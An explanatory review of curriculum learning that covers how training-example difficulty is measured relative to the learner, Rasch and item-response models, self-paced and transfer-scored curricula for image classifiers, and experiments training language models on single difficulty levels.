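# Measuring training difficulty relative to the learner, and mixing easy, medium and hard examples

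## What difficulty means for a learning system

Curriculum learning means arranging a machine-learning system's training examples, such as labelled photographs, sentences with their translations, or mathematics problems with answers, by difficulty. Researchers have tried starting with the easy examples, training only on the hard ones, and mixing difficulty levels in chosen proportions, and their results conflict. According to the summary in *Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), curriculum learning has helped with small or noisy data sets and in some reinforcement learning, but has done no better than random order with large, clean data sets.

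*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of how developers select data for large language models, finds no rigorous definition of difficulty that the field accepts. An example is hard only relative to a learner, meaning the model under training in its current state. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning*, two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each made eight attempts at every problem in a mathematics collection called DeepScaleR-40K. Most problems got either eight right answers or none. The small model's results leaned towards none and the large model's towards eight, so the same collection was demanding for the small model and too easy to train the large one well.

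The idea of fitting the task to the learner is older than machine learning. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a "zone of proximal development", the tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with some help. Which tasks fall in that zone depends on the child and changes over time. Early work on neural networks was cruder. In "Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small" (1993), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when simple sentences came first, or when Elman restricted its memory at the start and widened it later. "Curriculum Learning" (2009), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gave the practice its name. In one experiment, they trained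 networks to classify geometric shapes, with regular shapes before stretched ones. In another, they trained a language model with a vocabulary that grew from common words to rarer ones. In both experiments the designer decided in advance what was easy.

### Scoring, mixture and order

An experiment on training difficulty involves three choices: how to score the difficulty of each example, what proportion of the training set comes from each difficulty level (the mixture), and whether those proportions change during training. A rule that changes them is a curriculum. For example, training a model only on hard problems, in random order, tests a mixture without a curriculum.

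Published work often fails to separate these choices. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 curriculum strategies for language tasks from 90 papers and distinguishes the scoring rule from the "scheduler", the rule that turns scores into exposure during training. In one example, the 67,349 training sentences and phrases in SST-2, a set of film review excerpts, are sorted by length and divided into five equal stages. One scheduler trains the model only on the newest fifth at each stage, while a cumulative scheduler also keeps the earlier fifths. By stage three, both have reached examples of the same length, but the first draws from 13,470 examples and the second from 40,410.

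The two schedulers differ most in the last stage, when the first trains on only the longest fifth of the examples and the cumulative one trains on the whole set. Both count as "easy to hard" and use the same length scores, so if one produces a better model, the ordering by length cannot be the reason. The mixture of examples at each stage is the more likely cause.

Difficulty scores can cause two further confusions. When the score depends on the current model, it changes as the model improves, so the average difficulty of the training data can fall even though the scheduler has changed nothing. Some scores also rate bad data as hard. For example, a good classifier has a large error on a mislabeled photograph, so the photograph looks very difficult. A strategy that postpones such examples may succeed because it filters out mistakes, which Toborek and colleagues treat as a different aim from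 teaching in a sensible order.

### Training on answers and training on attempts

The effect of a hard example on a learner depends on the training method. Most of the recent experiments use language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on correct answers. Each step raises the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Even a problem the model has never solved can change it, because the training data includes the solution.

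In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the learner writes its own attempts and is not shown a solution. A program checks whether each result is right, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms for this. The learner makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. *DARE* (2026) explains that this removes the need for the separate network that PPO, an older method, trains to estimate how well an attempt should go. If every attempt gets the same score, the comparison provides no training signal, so the learner gains nothing from problems that are currently far too easy or far too hard for it.

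### Measures of difficulty

Absolute measures of difficulty are based on the example itself or on people's judgement, and they give the same value for every learner. The simplest is sentence length. Another is the number of reasoning steps, which ranges from two to ten in the annotated solutions of GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) list others, including the school grade of a science question and an expert's rating of it as easy, medium or hard. Such measures take little effort to obtain and are available before training starts, but they do not always match how difficult an example is for a model. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) graded questions on Indian financial regulation by reasoning steps, and accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of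 twelve models.

Panel measures count how many models in a fixed group solve the example. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, use the share of a panel of eight models that fail, so a problem that six of them miss has a difficulty of 0.75. They point out that this number depends on the panel, so adding two stronger models will probably lower it even though the problem is the same. When they study a particular model, they remove it from the panel so that its own answers don't affect the score. A plain count also gives every model equal weight, however strong it is. Inamdar and colleagues criticize the C-score, an earlier measure that pools the results of many trained models, for the same reason.

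Relative measures of difficulty use the learner's own behaviour, and the choice of measure depends partly on the training method. Where a reference answer exists, the usual measure is loss. *ZPD Detector* (2026) averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token of the reference answer. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on that example, and one that gives every token 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, difficulty can be measured from the model's confidence in the correct label. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, saved twelve snapshots of each model during training and recorded the average probability it gave the correct label (confidence), how often it was right (correctness), and how much that probability varied between snapshots (variability).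 These measures are available only after a model has trained on the data.

For problems with checkable answers, the natural measure of difficulty is the success rate, written *p*, which is the share of the learner's attempts that are correct. HKUNLP, a language-processing group at the University of Hong Kong, describes using it to filter problems in POLARIS, a published recipe for reinforcement learning. The model about to be trained attempts each candidate problem eight times, and the developers drop every problem it gets right all eight times. This left 53,000 problems for one 7-billion-parameter model. For another model, Qwen3-4B, a further pass cut the set to 30,000.

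Eight attempts at a problem give only a rough estimate of a learner's success rate, because only nine scores are possible. A score of zero is easy to misread. A learner with a true success rate of 10% fails all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power), so many "unsolved" problems are merely unlikely to be solved in so few tries. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on choosing problems during training, also warns that scores fixed before training become outdated as the model changes.

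The survey of language-task curricula shows how common each kind of measure is. Of the 107 strategies that Toborek and colleagues catalogue:

| Source of the difficulty score | Example | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| A model's results on the task | loss, confidence, a teacher model's score | 46 |
| People or the text, without regard to the task | sentence length, word rarity | 24 |
| People or the text, with regard to the task | proof steps, disagreement among annotators | 18 |
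| A model, without regard to the task | how improbable a language model finds the text | 9 |
| A combination | sentence length plus loss | 10 |

Many of the 46 strategies in the top row take their difficulty score from a teacher or another auxiliary model, or compute it once and freeze it, so they do not measure difficulty relative to the learner as it trains. Across the whole table, only 23 strategies recompute difficulty throughout training from the model's current state, and only one uses the model's success rate. The catalogue covers conference papers in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so it leaves out much of the reinforcement learning work in which success rates are the usual choice.

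### The Rasch model

A formula from educational testing shows how one problem can have a fixed difficulty and still be hard for some learners and easy for others. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960, and it is the simplest member of a family called item response theory. It gives each test taker an ability and each problem a difficulty, both on the same scale, and sets

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

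Only the difference counts. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%. Take a problem of difficulty 1. A learner of ability −1 is two units short of it and solves it 12% of the time. A learner of ability 0 solves it 27% of the time, and one of ability 2 solves it 73% of the time. An easier and a harder problem fill out the picture:

| | Learner at −1 | Learner at 0 | Learner at 2 |
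|---|---|---|---|
| Problem of difficulty 0 | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| Problem of difficulty 1 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Problem of difficulty 3 | 2% | 5% | 27% |

Suppose a developer wants problems with success rates between 20% and 80%. The weakest learner in the table would train only on the problem of difficulty 0, the middle one on those of difficulty 0 and 1, and the strongest on those of difficulty 1 and 3. But the problems have the same order of difficulty for all three learners, so a learner moves up the same list as it improves.

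To use the formula, a researcher collects a grid of right and wrong answers, with models in place of pupils, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with just over 20 language models in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. Kordi and colleagues used existing results from a public leaderboard, which covered at least 4,354 models for each of six test collections. The result is a more refined panel measure that also places each model on the scale.

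This simple formula does not account for guessing, although a model that picks at random gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. It also assumes that every problem separates strong from weak learners equally sharply. If all the models have answered all the problems, two problems with the same number of correct answers get the same difficulty, regardless of which models solved them. *RIDE* (2025) describes a pair of questions for which this seems wrong. The same share of models, 37.14%, solved each question, but four strong models solved one and missed the other. A fit that accounts for which models succeeded gives the questions difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778.

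### One ranking or many

The Rasch model assumes that learners differ in ability but share the same ranking of problems by difficulty. For real models, the ranking itself may also differ. Suppose Model A solves geometry problems 73% of the time and counting problems 38% of the time, while Model B does the reverse. No single pair of difficulty scores can fit both models, because geometry is easier for A and counting is easier for B. More training might improve either model without making their rankings match.

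A small extension of the formula allows some of this. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a "discrimination", which measures how sharply a problem separates strong learners from weak ones. Take one problem with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and another with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A learner of ability 0 solves them 12% and 44% of the time, and a learner of ability 2 solves them 88% and 68% of the time, so which problem is harder depends on the learner. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds that the two-parameter model fits better than Rasch's on all 53 of its data slices. That is weak evidence, since a model with an extra parameter should fit at least as well. The paper's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, are more telling. Compared with the English version,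 21% of questions had a significantly different difficulty in Spanish, and 69% did in Swahili. Translation may account for part of this, but the subject matter of the questions was the same.

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, challenge the shared ranking using the answers of 112 language models to questions from ten benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model and found many questions with discrimination near or below zero, which means that stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones, or did worse. When they compared models in pairs, the nominally stronger one regularly missed questions that the weaker one had solved. They instead place each model and each question in a space of many dimensions. A question's direction represents its subject, and its distance from the origin represents its difficulty. A model's ability on a question depends on how far the model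 extends in that direction, so two models can be strong in different directions, as A and B are.

The comparison of pairs is weaker evidence than it appears, because chance alone produces such reversals under the Rasch model. In the table above, the learner at ability 2 fails the problem of difficulty 1 on 27% of attempts, so it will also miss about 27% of the problems at that level that the learner at 0 solves. Negative discrimination is harder to explain by chance, though a wrong answer key would also produce it.

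Other evidence suggests that language models tend to find the same things difficult. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that a single dimension of ability may be enough to describe them, because they all learn first by predicting internet text. In *RealFin* (2026), ranking classes of finance questions by accuracy gave nearly the same order for ten models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation). *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.86 between two models from different companies over eighteen Vietnamese school exams, though neither model's order resembled that of the human candidates. However, these two results compare whole exams or classes of question, and averaging over many questions hides disagreement about individual ones.

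Models agree less closely on the difficulty of individual problems. Bao and colleagues reworded each mathematics problem in seven ways and noted how often a model changed its answer. The more often one model did so, the larger the share of other models that failed the problem, with a correlation of 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on another. The correlation was still about 0.49 on average when they kept only the problems that the model had answered correctly. One model's instability on a problem therefore only partly predicts how other models will do. Most likely, language models share a rough ranking of kinds of problem but differ on many individual ones.

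How a developer should choose training data depends on how much difficulty rankings differ between learners. If learners share a ranking, a panel can grade a collection of problems once, and each new learner needs only a short test to place it on that ranking. When rankings are specific to each learner, the developer has to measure difficulty on the learner itself. Eight attempts at each of 40,000 problems come to 320,000 written solutions, and the developer has to generate a new set whenever the learner has changed enough that the old scores are out of date.

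## Image classifiers trained in order of difficulty

Of the ways to measure difficulty on the learner itself, using its loss takes the least extra computation, because training computes the loss anyway. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) used the loss to build a curriculum without anyone ranking the examples. Over the next decade, researchers working mostly on image classifiers compared the learner's current loss with scores from a different network or from the learner after it had finished training. By 2021 they had also tested whether the order of examples matters at all.

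### Self-paced learning

Ordinary training looks for the weights *w* that minimize the sum of the losses fᵢ(w) over all examples, plus a penalty r(w) that discourages extreme weights. Self-paced learning gives each example a switch vᵢ, which is either 0 or 1, and minimizes

r(w) + Σ vᵢ (fᵢ(w) − T)

over the weights and the switches together. T is a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues write as 1/K.

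With the weights held fixed, an example whose switch is 0 adds nothing to the total, and one whose switch is 1 adds its loss minus the threshold T. That amount is negative exactly when the loss is below T, so keeping every example with a current loss below T and dropping the rest minimizes the total. Suppose T is 0.5 and four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 1.0. The first two are kept because they add −0.3 and −0.05, while the other two are dropped because they would add 0.1 and 0.5.

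The algorithm then holds the switches fixed, trains on the examples it kept, and repeats both steps. After each round it raises the threshold by 30%. If the losses in this illustration stayed the same, the third example would enter in the next round, when T reaches 0.65, and the last would enter two rounds later, but in practice the losses change as the model trains. Kumar and colleagues began with two rounds of ordinary training to get usable losses, and chose a first threshold that admitted more than half the examples. By the end, the model trained on all of them.

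Their learners were linear classifiers, not deep networks, and also had to guess a hidden fact about each example, such as where an animal is in a photograph. Bad early guesses can trap such a model in a poor solution, and leaving out the hard examples at first was meant to prevent this. The clearest evidence comes from a task with DNA sequences, where the hidden fact was the position of a short pattern. Ordinary training got stuck at 50% test error, the same as random guessing, in 18 of 100 runs, while self-paced learning got stuck in only one.

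The gains on images were small. For photographs of six kinds of mammal, average test error fell from 16.9% to 15.4%. Each of the five test splits had only about 27 images, so the gain was about two images across all five. On four pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, the best test error improved for one pair and stayed the same for the other three, while average training time rose from 18 to 53 minutes. Kumar and colleagues compared their method only with training on everything at once, so training on a randomly chosen set that grew at the same rate might have helped as much.

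### Loss under the best model and under the current one

Self-paced learning prioritizes examples with a low current loss, while hard example mining and boosting prioritize examples with a high one. All three methods had produced good results. In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) explained how both preferences could be right by giving each example two scores. Ψ measures how badly the best possible model fits the example, and Υ measures how badly the current model fits it (Ψ² and Υ² are the corresponding losses). A mislabeled photograph has a high Ψ however well the learner is doing. A clear photograph of an animal that the learner cannot yet recognize has a low Ψ and a high Υ.

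Their theorems are about linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and the loss is the squared error. Each training step takes one example and moves the weights in the direction that reduces its loss, by an amount that depends on a step size η. Let λ be the distance from the current weights to the best ones. The expected progress Δ is the average fall in the square of that distance after one step on an example of difficulty Ψ:

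Δ(Ψ) = 4ηλ² E[r² cos²θ] − 4η²λ² E[r⁴ cos²θ] − 4η²Ψ² E[r²]

Here r is the length of the example's input vector, θ is the angle between that vector and the direction from the current weights to the best ones, and E is an average over the data. Only the last term, which is negative, contains Ψ, so progress slows as Ψ rises. The paper's abstract reverses this relationship, which contradicts the theorem and proof. The formula assumes that labels are as likely to lie above the best model's prediction as below it by the same amount.

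A second theorem shows that, among examples with the same Ψ, progress is faster when the current loss is higher, provided the step size is small and the data distribution meets a technical condition.

Both effects occur in a model that has a single weight and predicts that weight's value for every example. Suppose the weight is now 1, the best value is 3, and η is 0.1, so each step moves the weight a fifth of the way towards the example's label.

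| Label | Ψ | Υ | New weight | Fall in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.84 |

The average progress is 1.44 when Ψ is 0, 1.40 when it is 1, and 1.08 when it is 3, so examples that the best model fits well bring more progress on average. But of the two examples with a Ψ of 1, the one with the higher current loss brings far more progress. The ideal example is therefore one that the best model would fit well but the current model does not. Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, call Ψ "global" difficulty and Υ "local" difficulty, and prove similar results for a common classification loss.

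Current loss alone doesn't reliably predict progress. Weinshall and colleagues prove that for some models, including those close enough to the best one, progress falls as current loss rises. If the weight in the example were already 3, a label of 4 would move it 0.2 away from that value, and a label of 6 would move it 0.6 away.

The theorems give only modest support to curricula. The term containing Ψ is multiplied by η², so easy examples have only a slight advantage when steps are small. In the table, the difference between a Ψ of 0 and a Ψ of 1 is 0.04. The advantage is also the same at any distance from the best weights, so the formula doesn't explain why, in experiments, curricula help most at the start of training. Linear regression has a single best solution that ordinary training also reaches, so the theorems are about speed and not final accuracy.

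### Transfer and self-taught scores

To use Ψ, a developer needs a substitute for the best possible model, which nobody has. Weinshall and colleagues used a large network already trained on other photographs. They ran each training image through it, trained a simple classifier on the activity in its next-to-last layer, and counted an image as easy if the classifier was confident about it. They passed only the resulting ranking to the new network. This transfer score measures how difficult an image is for another model.

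The main tests used groups of five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A network with 1.2 million parameters learned faster at first with the curriculum, but ended at the same accuracy as without it. A network with only 4,557 parameters learned faster at first and also ended at a higher accuracy. The gain in final accuracy was larger for classes that are hard to tell apart, such as different small mammals, than for a set of camels, clocks, buses, dolphins and orchids.

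Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, pointed out a flaw in these experiments. Starting with a small part of the data has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, the setting that controls step size. The 2018 study had not tuned the learning rate separately for each training method, so its gains might have come from a poorly chosen learning rate. Hacohen and Weinshall repeated the comparison with tuning. For their smaller network, they tried about as many combinations of settings for ordinary training as for the curriculum.

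They also added a self-taught score, which rates each image's difficulty by the network's own confidence in the correct label after ordinary training. The network then trains again from scratch, with easy images first. On the small-mammals task, with 50 repetitions, the transfer and self-taught scores raised final accuracy by similar amounts. Scoring by current loss, as in self-paced learning, lowered accuracy throughout training, most of all at the start.

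This fits the two-score theory. The self-taught score approximates Ψ, while the self-paced score is Υ, and choosing a low Υ selects the examples from which the current model has least to learn. The similar gains also suggest that the transfer score does not depend on the other network's extra photographs, since the self-taught score used none. The self-taught score requires a second training run. Repeating the procedure to refine the scores did not help and, after many rounds, did harm.

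Hacohen and Weinshall call their scheduler a pacing function. In their main version, the learner starts with a small set of the easiest images, and the set grows by a constant factor at regular intervals. If it started at 10% of the images and doubled every 100 steps, it would reach 20%, 40% and 80%, and then include every image at step 400. A simpler version, which trained on the easiest images for a while and then on all of them, worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from the beginning of training.

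The curriculum learned faster and ended at a higher accuracy in all six of their test cases:

- a moderate-sized network on the small-mammals task, on all of CIFAR-10 (a similar collection with ten classes), on all of CIFAR-100, and on seven classes of cats from ImageNet, a large photograph collection
- a larger network of a standard design, VGG, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The gains were larger on harder tasks and smaller for VGG, which was tested with only three repetitions. On the small-mammals task, adding images at the same kind of pace but in random order gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, which suggests that the order caused the gain.

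### A test of 540 schedules

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, reached a different conclusion after training more than 25,000 models. They first trained networks without a curriculum and recorded when each network began to classify each image correctly and kept doing so. Across 142 combinations of network design and training procedure, similar designs learned the images in a similar order. Different difficulty scores also largely agreed, except that the loss of a ResNet-18 late in training had almost no correlation with the other scores, probably because the network had memorized the images. The learner's own loss can therefore stop being a useful measure of difficulty after enough training.

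The main experiment used the C-score, a panel measure fixed before training, which estimates how often networks trained without a given image classify it correctly. It combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) to make 540 schedules. It ran each schedule three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100, using a larger network, ResNet-50.

With so many schedules, the best one will look good by luck. Even if all 180 pacing functions were equally good, the best of 180 results would typically lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and took the best group average as their baseline. Many schedules in all three orders beat the plain average of ordinary training, but none beat the fairer baseline by a statistically significant margin.

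Random order did as well as easy-first order, and produced the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Easy-first order also gave no advantage on FOOD101, whose 75,000 training photographs of dishes are larger than CIFAR-10's images. Any small gain must therefore come from the growing size of the training set, not from the ranking. The ranking may not help because the networks already learn easy images first. When Wu and colleagues checked the order in which networks learned images under one pacing function, only hard-first training changed it much.

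They found two exceptions, the first of which was short training. On CIFAR-100, easy-first order gave no benefit in runs of 17,600 steps, but it helped in runs of 1,760 steps and helped more in runs of 352, about one pass through the data. In the shortest runs, random order with a growing training set also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of images instead of seeing each image once.

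The second exception was mislabeled data. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels and recalculated the difficulty scores. Easy-first order then did best by a large margin at every noise level. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never used the mislabeled images, so those gains came from filtering the data rather than from the order. Both exceptions also appeared on food photographs, though the noisy-label test there used only one run per schedule.

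The null result applies to difficulty scores fixed before training. Wu and colleagues note that their design cannot cover self-paced methods, which re-rank examples as the learner changes. They also warn against generalizing to tasks unlike those in their image datasets.

### Later tests of ordering

The size of the network relative to the task is one of several differences that might explain why Hacohen and Weinshall found gains and Wu and colleagues did not. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) analyses a simplified classification problem mathematically and finds that surplus parameters can reduce the benefit of a curriculum. This matches the 2018 experiments, where only the tiny network ended at a higher accuracy.

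Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a new transfer score. It rates an image as hard when the scoring network doubts the correct label and leans towards one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat. Training began with 10,000 images and added another 10,000 every 20 passes. They tried two learning-rate schedules, one falling steadily over the whole run and one restarting whenever new images arrived. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

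| Order | ResNet-18, steady | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, steady | VGG-16, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images from the start | 89.20 | 88.30 | 89.57 | 89.48 |
| Growing set, random | 84.44 | 87.30 | 88.05 | 89.01 |
| Growing set, easy first | 86.13 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 88.75 |
| Growing set, hard first | 79.94 | 86.43 | 87.18 | 88.64 |

Training on a growing set of examples never matched ordinary training. On ResNet-18, easy-first order beat random order by 1.7 points under the steady learning rate schedule but by only 0.2 points with restarts, so most of its apparent advantage depended on the learning rate. On VGG-16, easy-first order did slightly worse than random order under both schedules.

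Easy-first order did lead early on, with 69.8% accuracy after the first 10,000 images, compared with 61.1% for random order. Kommalage and colleagues present this as a way to train with less data, but their ranking came from a network trained on all 50,000 images. When they trained the scoring network on only a tenth of the images, its ranking was almost useless. The method may save computation if many learners can share one ranking, but it does not reduce the number of labelled images needed.

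*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) isolates the effect of order more directly by using each difficulty level the same amount in total and changing only when it appears. A fixed mixture had a similar average accuracy to easy-to-hard training, but did better on easy items and worse on hard ones. Hard-to-easy training often lowered performance. Order can therefore change which items a model learns well even when average accuracy, the main measure in the image experiments, barely changes.

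## Language models trained on one difficulty level at a time

Some researchers train a language model on a single difficulty level and test it on the others, rather than varying the order of easy and hard examples as a curriculum does. They first did this because labeling hard questions is expensive. Hard questions take longer to answer, and experts often get them wrong. On some specialized physics problems, people who have a doctorate or are working towards one make mistakes up to 40% of the time. If models could learn to answer hard questions from easy examples, developers would need far fewer labels for hard questions.

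### Easy examples and hard tests

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) concluded that easy examples work almost as well as hard ones. They used four datasets: GSM8K, school science questions from ARC, high-school and college science and mathematics questions from MMLU, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no trivia questions require combining several facts.

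They measured difficulty in seven ways, though not every collection had all seven. Six were absolute measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and of the answer. In GSM8K, for example, problems with two or three reasoning steps counted as easy and those with six or more as hard. The seventh was a panel measure based on the losses of smaller models.

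The main learner was Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. In one method, in-context learning, Hase and colleagues put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. In two other methods, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity or trained a small set of added weights, usually on 160 examples. They could not use many more because hard questions were scarce and they needed most of them for testing.

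Their main statistic is the "supervision gap recovered". All three accuracies in it are on hard test questions:

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. These are the results for in-context learning:

| Collection | Difficulty measure | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
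|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Every estimate of the share of the gap that easy examples recover is between 70% and 100%, but only the ARC estimate is precise. On the other three collections, the true share could be less than half. The gap on ARC was small. Llama 2 answered 86% of all ARC questions correctly with no examples, and 92% with ten examples of mixed difficulty.

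The gap was much larger on GSM8K, where eight worked examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 5% to 56%. Eight word problems cannot teach arithmetic to a model that lacks it, so the examples must mostly have drawn out an ability the model already had. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way too. They also tested whether the model had learned only the answer format from the examples. On MMLU and StrategyQA, prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format did not explain the whole effect.

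Easy examples can be a better use of a labeling budget. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy labels rather than hard ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. But examples can be too easy. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples 57%.

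Other studies from the same year had differing results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, found that training on harder GSM8K problems made a model more consistent, meaning that when it could solve a hard problem, it more often solved an easier version too. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found that models improved most on questions similar in difficulty to those they had trained on.

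### Human and model difficulty

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human measures of difficulty partly caused the conflict. If people and models find different questions hard, a training set that people call easy contains many questions that are hard for a model. To check, they compared human measures with the Rasch difficulties they had estimated from the leaderboard results.

The rank correlations with model difficulty were mostly weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps had the second-highest correlation, 0.49, in GSM8K, but its correlation in MATH was −0.08. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, answer length had a correlation of −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models. In ARC, school grade and expert ratings had weak positive correlations.

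A third-grade ARC question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving falls in the hardest tenth for models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about how a dam can harm a river falls in the easiest tenth. Strong models may miss a simple question because its answer key is wrong, so Kordi and colleagues inspected samples from the hardest tenth of each collection. They found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of that tenth.

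These correlations probably understate the agreement in MATH, because the leaderboard uses only the problems that MATH rates as hardest, and cutting off most of a scale usually weakens its correlation with other measures. Length and school grade are also only rough guides to how well people would do on a question.

Li and colleagues had better human data. They used 667 questions from the United States medical licensing examination, each answered by more than 300 medical students, as well as English reading tests and the SAT, a college admission test. Language models' estimates of how hard each question was for students had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. Rasch difficulties calculated from the models' own answers matched the students' results even less well. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, which alone lowers the correlation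 because questions that nearly every model solves are hard to rank.

Arithmetic may be an exception. Ding and colleagues showed people pairs of questions and asked which was harder. On GSM8K, the majority vote agreed well with difficulty estimates fitted to models' results, whereas many participants struggled to rank pairs from ARC. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team had selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgement, so some of this agreement came from that selection.

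The mismatch weakens the case for easy data. Easy and hard sets chosen by school grade overlap heavily in difficulty for a model, so training on either would have similar effects. But the mismatch cannot fully explain the good results from easy examples, because Hase and colleagues also got good results when they defined difficulty by the losses of smaller models.

### Training on one tenth of a benchmark

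For their training experiment, Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six collections by Rasch difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning. The seven models, all already trained to follow instructions, came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning updated all of a model's weights and went through the bin five times.

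The bins differed greatly in size. The last column below gives the standard error of an accuracy of 50% measured on one bin, which follows from the number of questions:

| Collection | Content | Questions per bin | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | School and professional subjects | 1,203 | 1.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 525 | 2.2 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 132 | 4.4 |
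| MATH | Competition mathematics | 132 | 4.4 |
| ARC | School science | 117 | 4.6 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 76 | 5.7 |

Fine-tuned models improved most on test bins close in difficulty to the training bin, and less as the distance grew. On distant bins, they often did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with the next few bins but not with the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions.

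The pattern had exceptions. On ARC, fine-tuning made almost no difference, whichever bin the model trained on. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved over a moderate range of difficulties, but the Llama models improved on few bins. Otherwise, the results were similar for small and large models.

Kordi and colleagues recommend using a range of difficulties in both test and training data. Their results support the advice about testing, because a model that has improved on the hardest problems may have become worse at easy ones, and a test of only hard problems would miss this. The advice about training has less support because, as they acknowledge, they never trained on a mixture. A model trained on a few examples from every difficulty bin might improve on all of them, or it might improve less on each bin than a model trained only on problems of similar difficulty.

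Two of the 2024 studies did include mixtures. Ding and colleagues divided their training data into seven difficulty levels, trained a model on each, and trained another on a random set of the same size. On GSM8K and on American mathematics competitions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse after training on hard problems than after training on the random mixture. They trained on only one such mixture per collection. Yang and colleagues kept the training set at 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard ones, with three runs for each share. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a set with 80% hard and 20% easy problems beat one with only hard problems. Both results favour adding some easier problems to a hard set, but neither shows that using the full range of difficulty is best.

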